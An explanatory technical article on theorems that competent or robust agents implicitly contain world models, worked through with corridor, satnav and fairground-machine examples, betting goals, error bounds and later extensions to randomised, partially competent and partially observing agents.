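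There are also very many shifts. A binary variable has four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, setting it to 0 and setting it to 1. Two such variables have 16 combinations of interventions and ten have over a million, not counting mixtures. The outsider doesn't need all of these, but could still need 5,120 switching points to find the probabilities of each of ten variables for every setting of the other nine.

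The mixtures are essential. If the satnav could respond only to "no roadworks" and "roadworks everywhere", its choices would show only that the chance of a jam is at most 0.4 in the first case and at least 0.2 in the second. Both could be 0.3, in which case roadworks would have no effect on jams. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to still reveal part of the causal network, but do not prove how much.

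One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment, and who has to make good decisions without experimenting on them. Good doctors can do this for many treatments, but it's hard to believe that any doctor, or any trained system, is close to optimal for every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable.

The policy determines the causal model, but the agent need not represent that model internally. For example, a lookup table of the satnav's choices would yield the same model. The outsider also chooses the variables, so roadworks and jams need not correspond to anything inside the satnav.

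### When actions affect the environment

The theorem does not apply directly to the corridor, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment. In the corridor, the agent's moves change its position, which determines whether it succeeds. Most robots and most agents trained by reward also affect their utility in this way, which is called "mediation". Richens and Everitt ruled out mediation mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected their result to extend to cases that include it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

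Other assumptions remain. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, lists nine. The most restrictive is that the outsider already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and how their probabilities depend on these causes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls a garden sprinkler and knows what month it is. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can wet the grass. The agent gains utility from wet grass but loses some by using the sprinkler. The outsider has to know in advance how likely the grass is to be wet with and without the sprinkler and the rain. The outsider can then use the procedure to find how likely rain is in each month, but not to discover what the sprinkler does.

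Ceriscioli and Mohan partly avoid this limitation for sequential decisions by taking two consecutive steps and treating the earlier action as part of the environment, as though a fixed random rule had chosen it. The outsider can then intervene on that action like any other variable and infer its effects from the later decision. Suppose the corridor agent cannot see its position and the reward for each move depends on where it is. The outsider sets the earlier position to 0 and the earlier move to "right". The best next move now depends on the chance that the agent has reached 1, so the outsider can work out p_R from a switching point. Repeating this for other positions and moves gives all the transition probabilities, provided they don't change over time and no move is best in every position.

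This construction keeps only the reward from the second step, so the agent's policies must be optimal for that reward alone. An agent that maximizes its total reward might choose differently. The workshop version also covers only optimal agents and gives no error bound for agents with some regret.

The same method works with several agents. The outsider recovers the causal model from one robust agent, treating the other agents' policies as fixed parts of the environment, and can then use the model to calculate optimal policies for those agents. The other agents don't have to be competent, but the outsider must know the robust agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions.

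## Reading transition probabilities from an agent that can reach many goals

The satnav had one goal and had to cope with many changes to its environment. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), the conference version of *General agents contain world models*, instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Its proof shows how an outsider who knows that the agent is competent can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, without acting in the environment or looking inside the agent. Unlike Richens and Everitt's theorem, this result covers agents whose actions change the state, so it applies to the corridor.

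### Goals, depth and competence

Richens and colleagues write goals in a fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. A simple goal specifies some states, actions or combinations of the two, and whether the agent must reach them "now", "next" (one step later) or "eventually" (at any time from now on). An agent may have to achieve several simple goals in sequence, as in the exit goal, "eventually be at −2 or 2, next be at 0". Only the first arrival counts towards an "eventually", so the agent gets only one try at the exit.

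The word "or" can also join whole sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal consists of two sequences of three sub-goals, and the robot succeeds by completing either one. The depth of a composite goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

This family of goals leaves out some that matter in practice. It has no goals with deadlines and none that require a condition to hold at all times, such as "never drive onto the motorway". Richens and colleagues excluded goals such as "get there in exactly three steps" because these demand very fine control of the environment.

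The theorem applies to an agent that sees the state, doesn't randomise, and has a failure rate of at most δ for every goal of depth up to n. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out environments where a mistake can be permanent, such as one where a drone can crash.

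### Betting on ten attempts

Let p_R now be 0.7, and suppose an outsider wants to find this number from the agent's policy. The agent starts at −1. The outsider gives it a goal that involves ten attempts to move from 0 to 1. In each attempt the agent must eventually be at 0 and move right, and the attempt succeeds if the agent is at 1 on the next step. The agent can achieve the goal in two ways:

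- It moves right first, and at most k of the ten attempts then succeed.
- It moves left first, and more than k of the ten attempts then succeed.

The agent's first move only places a bet, and after that the other bet is lost. The move doesn't count as an attempt, because the agent isn't at 0 yet. It is one sub-goal and each of the ten attempts adds two, so the goal depth is 21.

After placing its bet, the agent has no influence over how many attempts succeed. It can always get back to 0 eventually, and each right move from there succeeds with probability 0.7 whatever happened before. The number of successes, X, therefore has a binomial distribution:

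P(X = r) = [10! / (r!(10 − r)!)] × 0.7ʳ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ʳ

The best possible chance of winning is P(X ≤ k) for the first bet and P(X > k) for the second. These are the values near the middle of the distribution:

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better bet | Failure rate of the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 | 0.46 |
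| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 | 0.82 |

As the outsider raises k from 0, an optimal agent first switches to "at most k" at k = 7, the median number of successes. An outsider who knows that the agent is optimal can conclude that p_R lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, because any other value would move the switch. The simplest estimate of p_R is the switching point divided by the number of attempts, 7/10, which equals the true value in this example.

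The mistake with the lowest failure rate in the table is betting on "more than 7" at k = 7, which fails at a rate of 1 − 0.38/0.62, or about 0.38. An imperfect agent with δ below 0.38 therefore has to make the same choice as an optimal agent at every k. The outsider still learns less from it than from an optimal agent, because an imperfect agent could make the same choices with a different p_R. If the outsider knows only that δ is at most 0.3, these choices are compatible with any p_R from 0.61 to 0.77.

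The outsider needs only the agent's first move for each goal, so the agent never has to carry out the attempts. The outsider can find the switch in at most four questions by halving the range of possible switching points with each question. Repeating this for each combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model.

### The error bound

Theorem 1 states the result for any transition. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the outsider's estimate, then

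|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses the two bets on either side of the switch. Suppose there are m attempts and the agent bets on both "more than k − 1" and "at most k". Given its failure rate, P(X ≥ k) and P(X ≤ k) must then both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is one half for an optimal agent. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of landing t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²) for any distribution, and the same holds below the mean. So k must be within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. The mean is mP and the standard deviation is √(mP(1 − P)), so dividing by m and substituting n = 2m + 1 gives the bound.

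For example, a goal depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.7, the error is at most √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. The outsider doesn't know P in advance, but P(1 − P) is at most 1/4, so the error is at most 0.075 for any P.

This bound is cautious, since it allows an error of 0.14 for an optimal agent and ten attempts, although the switching point puts p_R within about 0.055 of the estimate. When δ is small and there are many attempts, Richens and colleagues replace Chebyshev's inequality with a normal approximation and use a slightly different estimate. The error then has one term that shrinks as δ/√n and another as 1/n. For a nearly optimal agent, doubling the goal depth therefore roughly halves the error.

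If a transition is impossible, the bound is zero. No agent with δ below 1 would bet on something that cannot happen, so the outsider correctly finds all 30 of the corridor's zeros. But an estimate of zero doesn't show that a transition is impossible. With ten attempts, an optimal agent will bet on "no successes" for any event whose chance is below about 6.7%. Telling a 1% chance from zero takes at least 69 attempts, or a goal depth of 139, which is a serious limitation if the rare event is the dangerous one.

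### Goals for the very next step

Theorem 2 shows why the goals need several steps. Richens and colleagues call an agent *myopic* if it only has to bring about outcomes on the step after its first action. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no limits on any single transition probability.

To be optimal, such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of target states. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every action is equally good for every target, so any such list is optimal, whatever the probabilities of the outcomes. An outsider who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot rule out any value from 0 to 1 for a transition probability.

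Actions usually have different effects, but an outsider who knew the corridor's layout would still learn little more from myopic goals. If the goal is to be at 1 on the next step, the agent at 0 should move right whether p_R is 0.7 or 0.01. Other myopic goals can reveal which of p_L and p_R is larger, but they always compare one action with another. Goals involving repeated attempts compare different numbers of successes with the *same* action, which lets the outsider estimate its probability of success. Even a single attempt, which has a goal depth of 3, reveals whether p_R is above one half.

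### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five next states. Their agents estimated the transition probabilities from a record of 500 to 10,000 random steps, then planned with these estimates. For each record length, they trained ten agents on different random records and averaged the results.

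They used simpler bets, which pit a run of successes against a run of failures. In the corridor, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. An optimal agent prefers this to three failures in a row (0.027) but not to two (0.09). The procedure would estimate p_R at about 0.72 from this switch.

The average error of the recovered probabilities fell as the agents gained experience, from 0.157 after 500 steps to 0.034 after 10,000 for goals of depth 50. Asking about deeper goals also reduced the error, but mainly for experienced agents. Going from depth 10 to depth 600 cut it from 0.066 to 0.031 for the most experienced agents, and only from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least experienced. In 500 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action only five times on average, so its own estimates are poor, and asking about deeper goals only recovers those estimates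 more precisely.

The procedure worked even though the agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth and every level of experience, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goal the agents could handle at a given *average* failure rate.

The corridor helps to explain how an agent can fail so badly at some goals and still reveal an accurate model. Suppose an agent believes that p_R is 0.72 when it is really 0.7. It will prefer a bet on 100 successes in a row to a bet on 26 failures in a row. The failures are in fact nearly 80 times as likely, so the agent's failure rate on this goal is about 0.99. But an outsider who used its switching point would put p_R at 0.72, which is wrong by only 0.02. Deep goals punish tiny errors near the switching point,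 and a worst-case failure rate picks out exactly these goals. (Later theorems assume only average competence.)

The experiment is good evidence that the procedure tolerates realistic mistakes. It was a real test because the procedure had to recover the model from the agents' choices alone. But it is much weaker evidence about agents in general, because these agents had a model from the start. Li and colleagues remark that the model's location in an agent like this is no mystery, since its designers put it there. The experiment doesn't show that an agent trained without a model would come to have one, or that it would be competent enough at these bets for the procedure to work.

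### New goals and new environments

Unlike the satnav's policies, the corridor agent's policy doesn't reveal which variable causes which, only the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues argue that this is because the two agents have to know different things. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. To plan for any goal, an agent needs the probability of each new pair of values, given the present pair and its action. It doesn't need to know why certain values of X and Y tend to occur together. Almost any set of these probabilities could arise whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

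For example, let X be roadworks and Y a traffic jam. An agent that has learned how often each combination occurs can bet correctly on how many of the next ten days will have a jam without roadworks, whichever causes the other. But like the satnav trained only on ordinary days, it cannot predict what will happen once the council cancels all roadworks.

Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment. The causal network determines the transition probabilities but usually cannot be worked out from them. An agent could be optimal at every task in a simulator and still have no basis for acting well after someone changes one of the simulator's mechanisms.

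Transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they describe what happens when the agent acts. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs to achieve varied goals. They suggest there may be a hierarchy of abilities, each requiring more causal knowledge than the last.

### Betting instead of navigating

Only the agent's first move matters in the proof. Cifuentes points out that the agent could choose all its later moves at random, because the goals have no time limit. In the corridor, an agent that tossed a coin before every move would keep wandering back to 0 and moving right until it had made all ten attempts. Its chance of winning the bet would be the same as if it had walked straight back each time. So the goals test whether the agent can tell which of two events is more likely, not whether it can find its way around. Cifuentes uses this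 to extend the theorem to agents that can't see where they are, but suspects that the extension might fail if agents were penalized for being slow.

The theorem still holds, because an agent that is competent at every goal of depth n is competent at these bets too. Richens and colleagues present it as a strength that the proof uses so few goals, since competence at a small set of simple tasks is enough. But the proof's reliance on these bets affects which real agents the theorem covers. A warehouse robot could be excellent at fetching parcels without ever having to choose between "at most 7" and "more than 7". Ordinary tasks involve implicit bets, such as whether to take an unreliable shortcut, but each gives the outsider only one comparison, as the exit goal did. To get a precise value, the outsider needs a closely spaced series of bets on the same transition.

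The agent also has to bet before its first attempt. It can't try an unfamiliar motor a few times first, as a sensible person would, so it must already know how the environment works. An agent that starts out ignorant but learns quickly might be general in the everyday sense without meeting the theorem's standard for a "general agent". Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to do some learning while acting when it isn't feasible to learn a good model in advance.

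Competence is also hard to maintain as goals get deeper. An agent that loses 1% of its chance of success at each sub-goal has lost 63% of it after 100 sub-goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses actions based only on the goal and the present state, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. One therefore can't hold δ fixed and make the error arbitrarily small by increasing n.

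*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that the outsider also has to know that the agent performs well. Measuring a failure rate means comparing the agent with the best possible policy, and for these bets the best possible chance of success depends on the probability that the outsider is trying to find. Lu and colleagues, who certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, include the true probability among the inputs to their procedure. If the outsider instead watched the agent play out its bets to check that it wins at least half of them, they would see the attempts and could estimate p_R by counting the successes.

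Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could extract a world model from an agent that understands its environment better than they do, and then use this model to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The method suits this purpose because it works for any architecture and doesn't require access to the agent's internals. However, the guarantee applies only if the overseers can establish that the agent is competent in an environment they themselves don't understand.

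### Is there a model-free route to general agents?

A conference poster by Richens and colleagues sums up one consequence of the theorem as "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Model-free* methods train an agent without giving it an explicit component that predicts the effects of its actions. Richens and colleagues argue that a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, so these methods lack one of their apparent advantages, which is avoiding the difficult task of modelling a complicated world.

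One part of this argument is convincing. If a training method produces an agent that is competent in the theorem's sense, a model of the environment can be recovered by querying the agent repeatedly. Training the agent and then querying it is therefore a way to learn the model, so training the agent cannot require less data than learning the model does. Where the environment is too complicated or unpredictable to model accurately, no training method will produce an agent that is competent in this sense for long sequences of sub-goals.

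The theorem applies to the finished policy, however the agent acquired it, so it doesn't rule out producing general agents with model-free methods. The proposal to extract models from highly capable model-free agents depends on such agents being possible. The theorem also doesn't show that developers would do better to build in an explicit model. Richens and colleagues mention reasons to think so, such as learning from less data, but these are separate from the theorem.

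It also doesn't follow that the agent uses a model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They do claim that a capable network's internal activity must encode a world model, since that activity produces the policy. This is true only in a weak sense. To place the right bet at k = 7, the network only has to register that "at most 7" is more likely than "more than 7". It need not ever represent the number 0.7. The number may emerge only when the outsider compares the agent's answers to many different goals.

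The same distinction weakens their explanation of *emergent capabilities*, abilities that a system shows without specific training. They suggest that an agent trained on simple tasks has to learn a world model, which could then support tasks it has never seen. A policy that gets all the bets right contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the corridor. But if the agent is a table of correct bets, only the outsider can use that information. The agent couldn't work out which exit to take when given the exit goal, because that goal isn't in the table.

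## Agents that randomise or are competent at only some tasks

Richens and colleagues' guarantee applies to agents that never randomise and that have a single failure rate for every goal up to a given depth. Few trained agents meet either condition. Nayebi notes that many common training methods produce policies that randomise. Agents also tend to be competent at some tasks and not others. Lu and colleagues give the example of web tasks, where success often depends on one step, such as logging in or choosing the right version of a product. An agent has to know what that step does, but it can be quite wrong about pages it never needs.

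Lu and colleagues also try to prove that competence must be uneven. They show that no single bound below 1 limits a suboptimal agent's failure rate at every goal depth, but only for agents that don't randomise and have no memory. With the corridor's original probabilities (0.6 for left moves and 0.8 for right), an agent that always uses the left exit has a failure rate of 0.25 for one exit and 0.94 for ten in a row.

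But the lack of memory matters more here than the suboptimality. An agent without memory always makes the same move from 0 while pursuing a given goal, so it can never achieve "move right from 0, then later move left from 0", a depth-2 goal that is easy for an agent with memory. An agent with memory can be suboptimal without getting worse as goals get deeper. If its only fault is that it takes the worse exit on the first of several laps, its failure rate never exceeds 0.25. Lu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they later say that it holds for "any non-optimal agent". They assume uneven competence, which is realistic for trained agents, but they have not shown that it is unavoidable.

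### Randomised bets

Cifuentes keeps the single failure rate but allows the agent to randomise. The outsider offers the same bets as before, on whether at most k of n attempts will succeed. Suppose "at most k" is the better bet and wins with probability ½ + ε. If the agent places it with probability q, its chance of winning is at most

q(½ + ε) + (1 − q)(½ − ε).

For the failure rate to be at most δ, this must be at least (1 − δ)(½ + ε). Solving for q gives

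q ≥ 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

The agent therefore has to favour the better bet whenever ε is greater than δ/(2(1 − δ)). The same holds when "more than k" is better.

For example, let p_R be 0.7 again, with ten attempts and a δ of 0.2. The agent must favour the better bet whenever ε is above 0.125, so it favours "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 8. At k = 7, where ε is only 0.117, it could favour either bet. The outsider looks for the point where the agent's preference changes, which must be at k = 7 or k = 8.

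This works only if δ is below ½. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every bet wins half the time, so its failure rate is never above ½, but the outsider learns nothing from its answers. Randomising loosens the error bound. With 50 attempts, a δ of 0.1 and a p_R of 0.7, Cifuentes's bound is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The outsider also needs to know the probability of each answer, which could mean asking the same question many times.

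### Goals with two alternatives

The bet on ten attempts, written out in full, is a list of all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, joined by "or". Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences are enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. One sequence is a run of successes and the other is a run of failures, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment.

In the earlier example, which compared ten successes in a row with two failures and then with three, the agent's choices place p_R between 0.698 and 0.755. In general, if the longer run has n attempts, the switching point determines the ratio log p_R / log(1 − p_R) to within 1/n. Converting this ratio into a probability can magnify the error by a factor of at most order log n, so the final error is of order log n / n, which shrinks faster than the 1/√n in the original theorem. The result also holds for imperfect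 agents with δ below ½, though the proof then uses goals about three times as deep.

Cifuentes calls this a weaker requirement on the agent because there are far fewer goals of this kind. But each goal is very demanding, like the bet on 100 successes or 26 failures. An agent that keeps its failure rate below ½ on all of them must already have a precise value for p_R, which helps explain why the outsider's error shrinks so quickly.

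### Low regret on average

Nayebi drops the single failure rate and requires only that the average failure rate, δ̄, be low across the bets the outsider offers on every transition and every k from 0 to n. The agent may randomise, and it may fail completely at some bets, as the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment did.

The proof starts from one bet. Suppose the better option wins with probability ½ + m and the worse with ½ − m, and the agent chooses the worse one with probability w. Its chance of winning is ½ + m − 2mw, so its failure rate is

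δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

In the ten-attempt example, m is 0.35 at k = 5, so δ is 0.82w. If the agent's failure rate on this bet is 0.05, it chooses wrongly about 6% of the time. When m is close to zero, the failure rate gives little information about w, because choosing wrongly barely lowers the agent's chance of success.

Nayebi therefore picks a margin γ and treats close bets separately. On bets where m is at least γ, w is at most δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). On the others, the proof allows the agent to be wrong every time. By Chebyshev's inequality, these close bets all lie within t standard deviations of the expected number of successes, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), so there are at most about t√n of them for each transition. The outsider estimates each transition probability by adding up the agent's probabilities of betting "more than k", subtracting a half and dividing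 by n. The error, averaged over all transitions, is then at most

t/√n + δ̄/c,

plus terms of order 1/n.

With γ = ¼, c is 2/3 and t is √3. For 100 attempts and an average failure rate of 0.05, the bound is 0.173 + 0.075, or about 0.25. The smaller terms add up to 0.04. More attempts reduce only the first part, 0.173. Since c is always below 1, the bound never falls below the average failure rate.

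An average error of 0.25 is large. In the corridor, guessing that every transition has probability zero would give an average error of only 0.2, because most transitions are impossible. This problem gets worse in larger environments. With 100 states, the average transition probability is 0.01, so an agent that always bets "at most k" has an average failure rate of only about 0.01. The outsider would recover a model in which every transition has probability zero, which would have a small average error but be useless for planning. Nayebi excludes constant policies like this agent's from the theorems about hidden states, but not from this one. Low average regret is more informative if the average gives enough weight to the transitions that matter.

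### Interventions and counterfactuals

Nayebi also asks what causal knowledge the recovered model contains. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes questions about interventions ("what will happen if I press this switch?") from counterfactual questions ("I pressed this switch, but what would have happened if I had pressed the other one?"). Transition probabilities are enough to answer questions about interventions as long as choosing an action has the same effect as having it imposed from outside. Any slight difference between the two effects adds to the error. This holds only for interventions on the agent's own actions, not for outside changes such as cancelled roadworks.

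Even exact transition probabilities do not determine counterfactuals. Nayebi proves this with two environments, which we can picture as a lamp with two switches. In the first, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp will light, whichever switch the agent presses. In the second, the coin toss decides which switch works. Each switch lights the lamp half the time in both environments, so the same bets are optimal in both. But if the agent presses the left switch and the lamp lights, the right switch would also have lit it in the first environment and would not have in the second.

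None of the agent's goals depends on this difference, so the agent can be competent at them without knowing about it. The exception is an environment without chance, where the state and action determine what happens next, so the transition probabilities are enough to answer both kinds of question.

### Certifying one transition at a time

An average doesn't show which parts of the model are accurate. Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately. The agent bets on either *exactly* r successes in n attempts or *exactly* r + 1. An optimal agent chooses r when the transition probability P is below (r + 1)/(n + 1).

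For p_R = 0.7 and ten attempts, it first prefers the smaller number at r = 7, because seven successes are more likely than eight. The estimate is (7 + ½)/11, or 0.68. If δ is at most 0.1, the agent's answers are compatible with any value from 0.61 to 0.75. In general, for δ below ½, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

This is 0.08 in the example. The first term shrinks as 1/n, but the second doesn't shrink, so the bound is tight only when δ is very small. Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67% for n = 100, compared with 5.31% for Richens and colleagues' formula. However, n is the number of attempts in one formula and the goal depth in the other. At equal depth, the older bound would be about 3.7%.

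The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input. It uses the agent's answers to calculate a range, such as 0.61 to 0.75, and certifies the transition if the true probability lies inside. The error bound follows because the estimate lies in the same narrow range, but anyone running the algorithm must already know the true probability, so they have a better value than the estimate it returns.

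The algorithm therefore lets someone who already knows the true probabilities audit an agent. Lu and colleagues defend it on these grounds, describing certification as a "scoped audit". They suggest that the true probabilities could come from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. This is a reasonable use, but it can't give overseers the new knowledge that Richens and colleagues hope to extract.

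A certificate also doesn't show how the agent came to be correct. Suppose an agent treats every move in the corridor as if it succeeded 70% of the time. With ten attempts and a δ of 0.1, the algorithm would certify the agent's moves to the right, which do succeed at that rate. It would reject the agent's moves to the left, because 0.6 lies just outside the range.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, certified transitions had lower errors than uncertified ones, which is unsurprising because the algorithm selects transitions by comparing the agent's answers with the truth. They ran a more informative test in a maze with 625 positions, where the agent planned its route with a model estimated from experience. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when trying to reach a pen and paper placed at uncertified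 ones. This suggests that certificates can help predict where an agent will perform well, at least when it plans with an explicit model.

Lu and colleagues also ask what goes wrong if an outsider assumes competence where there is none. Suppose an agent's failure rate is above γ for some goal, but the outsider adopts a model in which it is at most δ, where δ is smaller than γ. Let V be the best possible chance of achieving the goal, which must be settled within n steps. For at least one state and action, the outsider's model must then assign more than

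(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n)

of the probability to the wrong next states. The reason is that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the chance of success only by a small amount at each step, so making a bad policy look good requires a sufficiently large error somewhere. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, V = 0.8 and ten steps, the error is at least 0.017.

Contrary to the theorem, the outsider can't always construct such a model. If the goal is to move right immediately and the agent moves left, no transition probabilities can make it look competent. The lower bound is still useful as a warning about what follows when such a model exists.

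### Models of what an agent can do

Certification finds the accurate parts of a model by checking them against the truth. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, instead limit the model to actions that the agent can use successfully. They consider a robot arm with high-level actions such as "pick up the red block". An action's *intent* is its intended result, given as a probability distribution over what happens while the robot carries it out. The action is an *affordance* in a given state if the actual distribution is close enough to the intended one. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is beside the block, but not when it is across the room.

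Their theorem covers agents that don't randomise. For each task up to a given depth, the probability that the agent's chance of success falls more than ζ short of the best possible must be at most δ. The outsider offers the usual bets, using only affordances, and picks the switching point that conflicts with the fewest answers. With 100 attempts and ζ and δ both at 0.1, the theorem's formula gives a probability of about 1.5% that the error exceeds 0.16. The theorem gives no guarantee for actions that aren't affordances, so the recovered model is partial.

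The proof assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is hard to justify. Mistakes that come from a false belief tend to cluster around the switching point, where they distort the estimate most. For example, an agent that believes p_R is 0.8 when it is 0.7 will be wrong about every bet between the two values. With 10,000 attempts, that is about 10% of the bets, which a δ of 0.1 allows. The outsider's estimate will then be wrong by 0.1, although the theorem implies that an error above 0.03 is almost impossible.

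In their experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues test whether partial models are useful for planning, without trying to recover a model from an agent's policy. In a simulated tabletop task, a robot had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the results of the robot's actions, and a search program used these predictions to choose actions. In the partial version, the language model first listed the actions possible in the current state, and the search considered only those.

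With three blocks, the full version, which considered every action, found no successful plan within its limit of four simulations. The partial version needed 2.75 simulations on average and completed the task in five steps. When given a correct list of possible actions, it took only two steps, so the language model's own lists were far from perfect. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 for the partial version and −0.84 for the full version. Each average comes from only four runs, and the partial version's results varied widely with seven blocks. The results are modest evidence that a planner benefits from ignoring impossible actions, but they don't bear on whether competence implies a model.

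## Hidden states and what an agent must remember

Richens and colleagues' proof assumes the agent always sees the state. Under partial observability, the outsider's method can fail even if the agent is optimal.

### Two machines that look the same

Consider a fairground machine with one button, which a player can press or leave alone. The display reads READY until the player presses the button, then WIN or LOSE, then READY again. While it reads READY, the machine is in one of two hidden states, A or B, and it picks between them with equal probability after each game. In one version, a press in A always wins and a press in B always loses. In the other, a press wins half the time in either state.

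The chance of a win from A is 1 in one version and ½ in the other, so the hidden dynamics differ. But in both versions each press wins half the time, whatever happened before, and any given record of presses and displays has the same probability in both. The same policies are therefore optimal in both versions for any goal that concerns only the display, and an outsider could never tell which version an optimal agent was playing by watching it pursue such goals.

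Nayebi gives the general reason. A bet on repeated attempts depends on a single transition probability when the agent sees the state, but otherwise the chance of winning is a mixture of the probabilities for all the hidden states that fit the observations. Many different sets of probabilities produce the same mixture.

### Beliefs and predictions

A *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state, given the history. In the corridor, with the original probabilities (0.6 for left moves and 0.8 for right) and a sensor that fails one time in ten, an agent that moved right from 0 and read FAIL has a belief state of 0.8 for position 1 and 0.2 for position 0. If it moves right again and reads FAIL again, the probabilities become 0.64 for position 2, 0.32 for position 1 and 0.04 for position 0. In general, if b is the old belief, a the action and o the new observation, the new belief is

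b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s, and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. FAIL is equally likely everywhere, so here only the moves change the belief.

A *predictive state representation* describes the agent's situation without mentioning hidden states. Nayebi takes the idea from 2001 work by Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh. A *test* is a sequence of actions and the observations that would count as success, such as "move right, and the sensor then reads 2". After the single right move and FAIL, this test succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58. The predictive state lists the success probability of every test in some family. The two fairground machines always have the same predictive state. Nayebi uses "predictive world model" for anything inside an agent that is enough to work out these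 probabilities, at least approximately. Having one is a weaker requirement than having a world model of the hidden transition probabilities.

Control theorists have known since the 1970s that belief states are sufficient for optimal control, so an agent that knows its belief state gains nothing from remembering the rest of its history. (A later section covers the search for belief states inside trained networks.) Whether an agent *needs* a belief state depends on its tasks. For the exit goal, the always-right agent needs no memory, even if its sensor never works.

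### Bets on tests

Nayebi therefore gives the agent prediction tasks. After some history, the agent reports whether a given test will succeed. The test's actions then run exactly as prescribed, and the agent wins if its report was right. The report is an extra output that does not affect the environment.

The lemma from the fully observed case, which limits how often a competent agent can choose the worse side of a clear bet, holds unchanged here. Suppose the agent's average failure rate is 0.05 and half the bets are clear, meaning that the success probability is at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. The agent then reports wrongly on at most 15% of the clear bets. These must include both likely successes and likely failures, because otherwise an agent that always gave the same report could score well.

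An agent can make all the right reports without knowing the probabilities. In Nayebi's example, a device has two hidden states that look alike at first. It shows a neutral signal, then either 0 forever or 1 forever, depending on its hidden state. Suppose 0 has probability r > ½. The best report for any test is then the one that would be right if the device showed 0. This is true whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so an outsider can't recover r even from a perfect agent's reports.

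To recover the probabilities, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. The outsider repeats the offer with K evenly spaced chances and takes the fraction of offers in which the agent prefers the test. For example, with tickets at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an optimal agent prefers a test with probability 0.72 to seven of the ten tickets, so the estimate is 0.7. The average squared error is at most

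2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where δ̄ is the average failure rate. With ten tickets and a δ̄ of 0.01, the typical error could be as large as 0.15.

The bound is loose because small errors add very little to the agent's loss. An agent that puts the probability at 0.8 when it is 0.7 chooses wrongly only for tickets between those values, which are about a tenth of the total. Each mistake loses 0.05 on average, so the overall loss is only 0.005. In general, an error of e adds a loss of about e²/2, so even a low failure rate allows a fairly large error.

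Each of these estimates covers a single test, but Nayebi also shows how to recover a rule that updates all the predictions after each action and observation. This requires a finite set of core tests whose probabilities change linearly, meaning that each new probability is a weighted sum of the old ones. The outsider queries the agent after several different histories and solves for the weights. The guarantee holds only for a highly competent agent. With two core tests, two actions and two observations, the average failure rate must be below about 0.6%, even for the most convenient choice of histories. Nayebi suggests that the method could suit restricted workflows that an operator can reset.

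### Is the extra report harmless?

Nayebi argues that having the agent report its bet loses no generality, because any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before it acts. Reporting has an advantage over Richens and colleagues' method, in which the agent bets by making a move. With hidden states, that move might change what the bet is about or reveal something about it.

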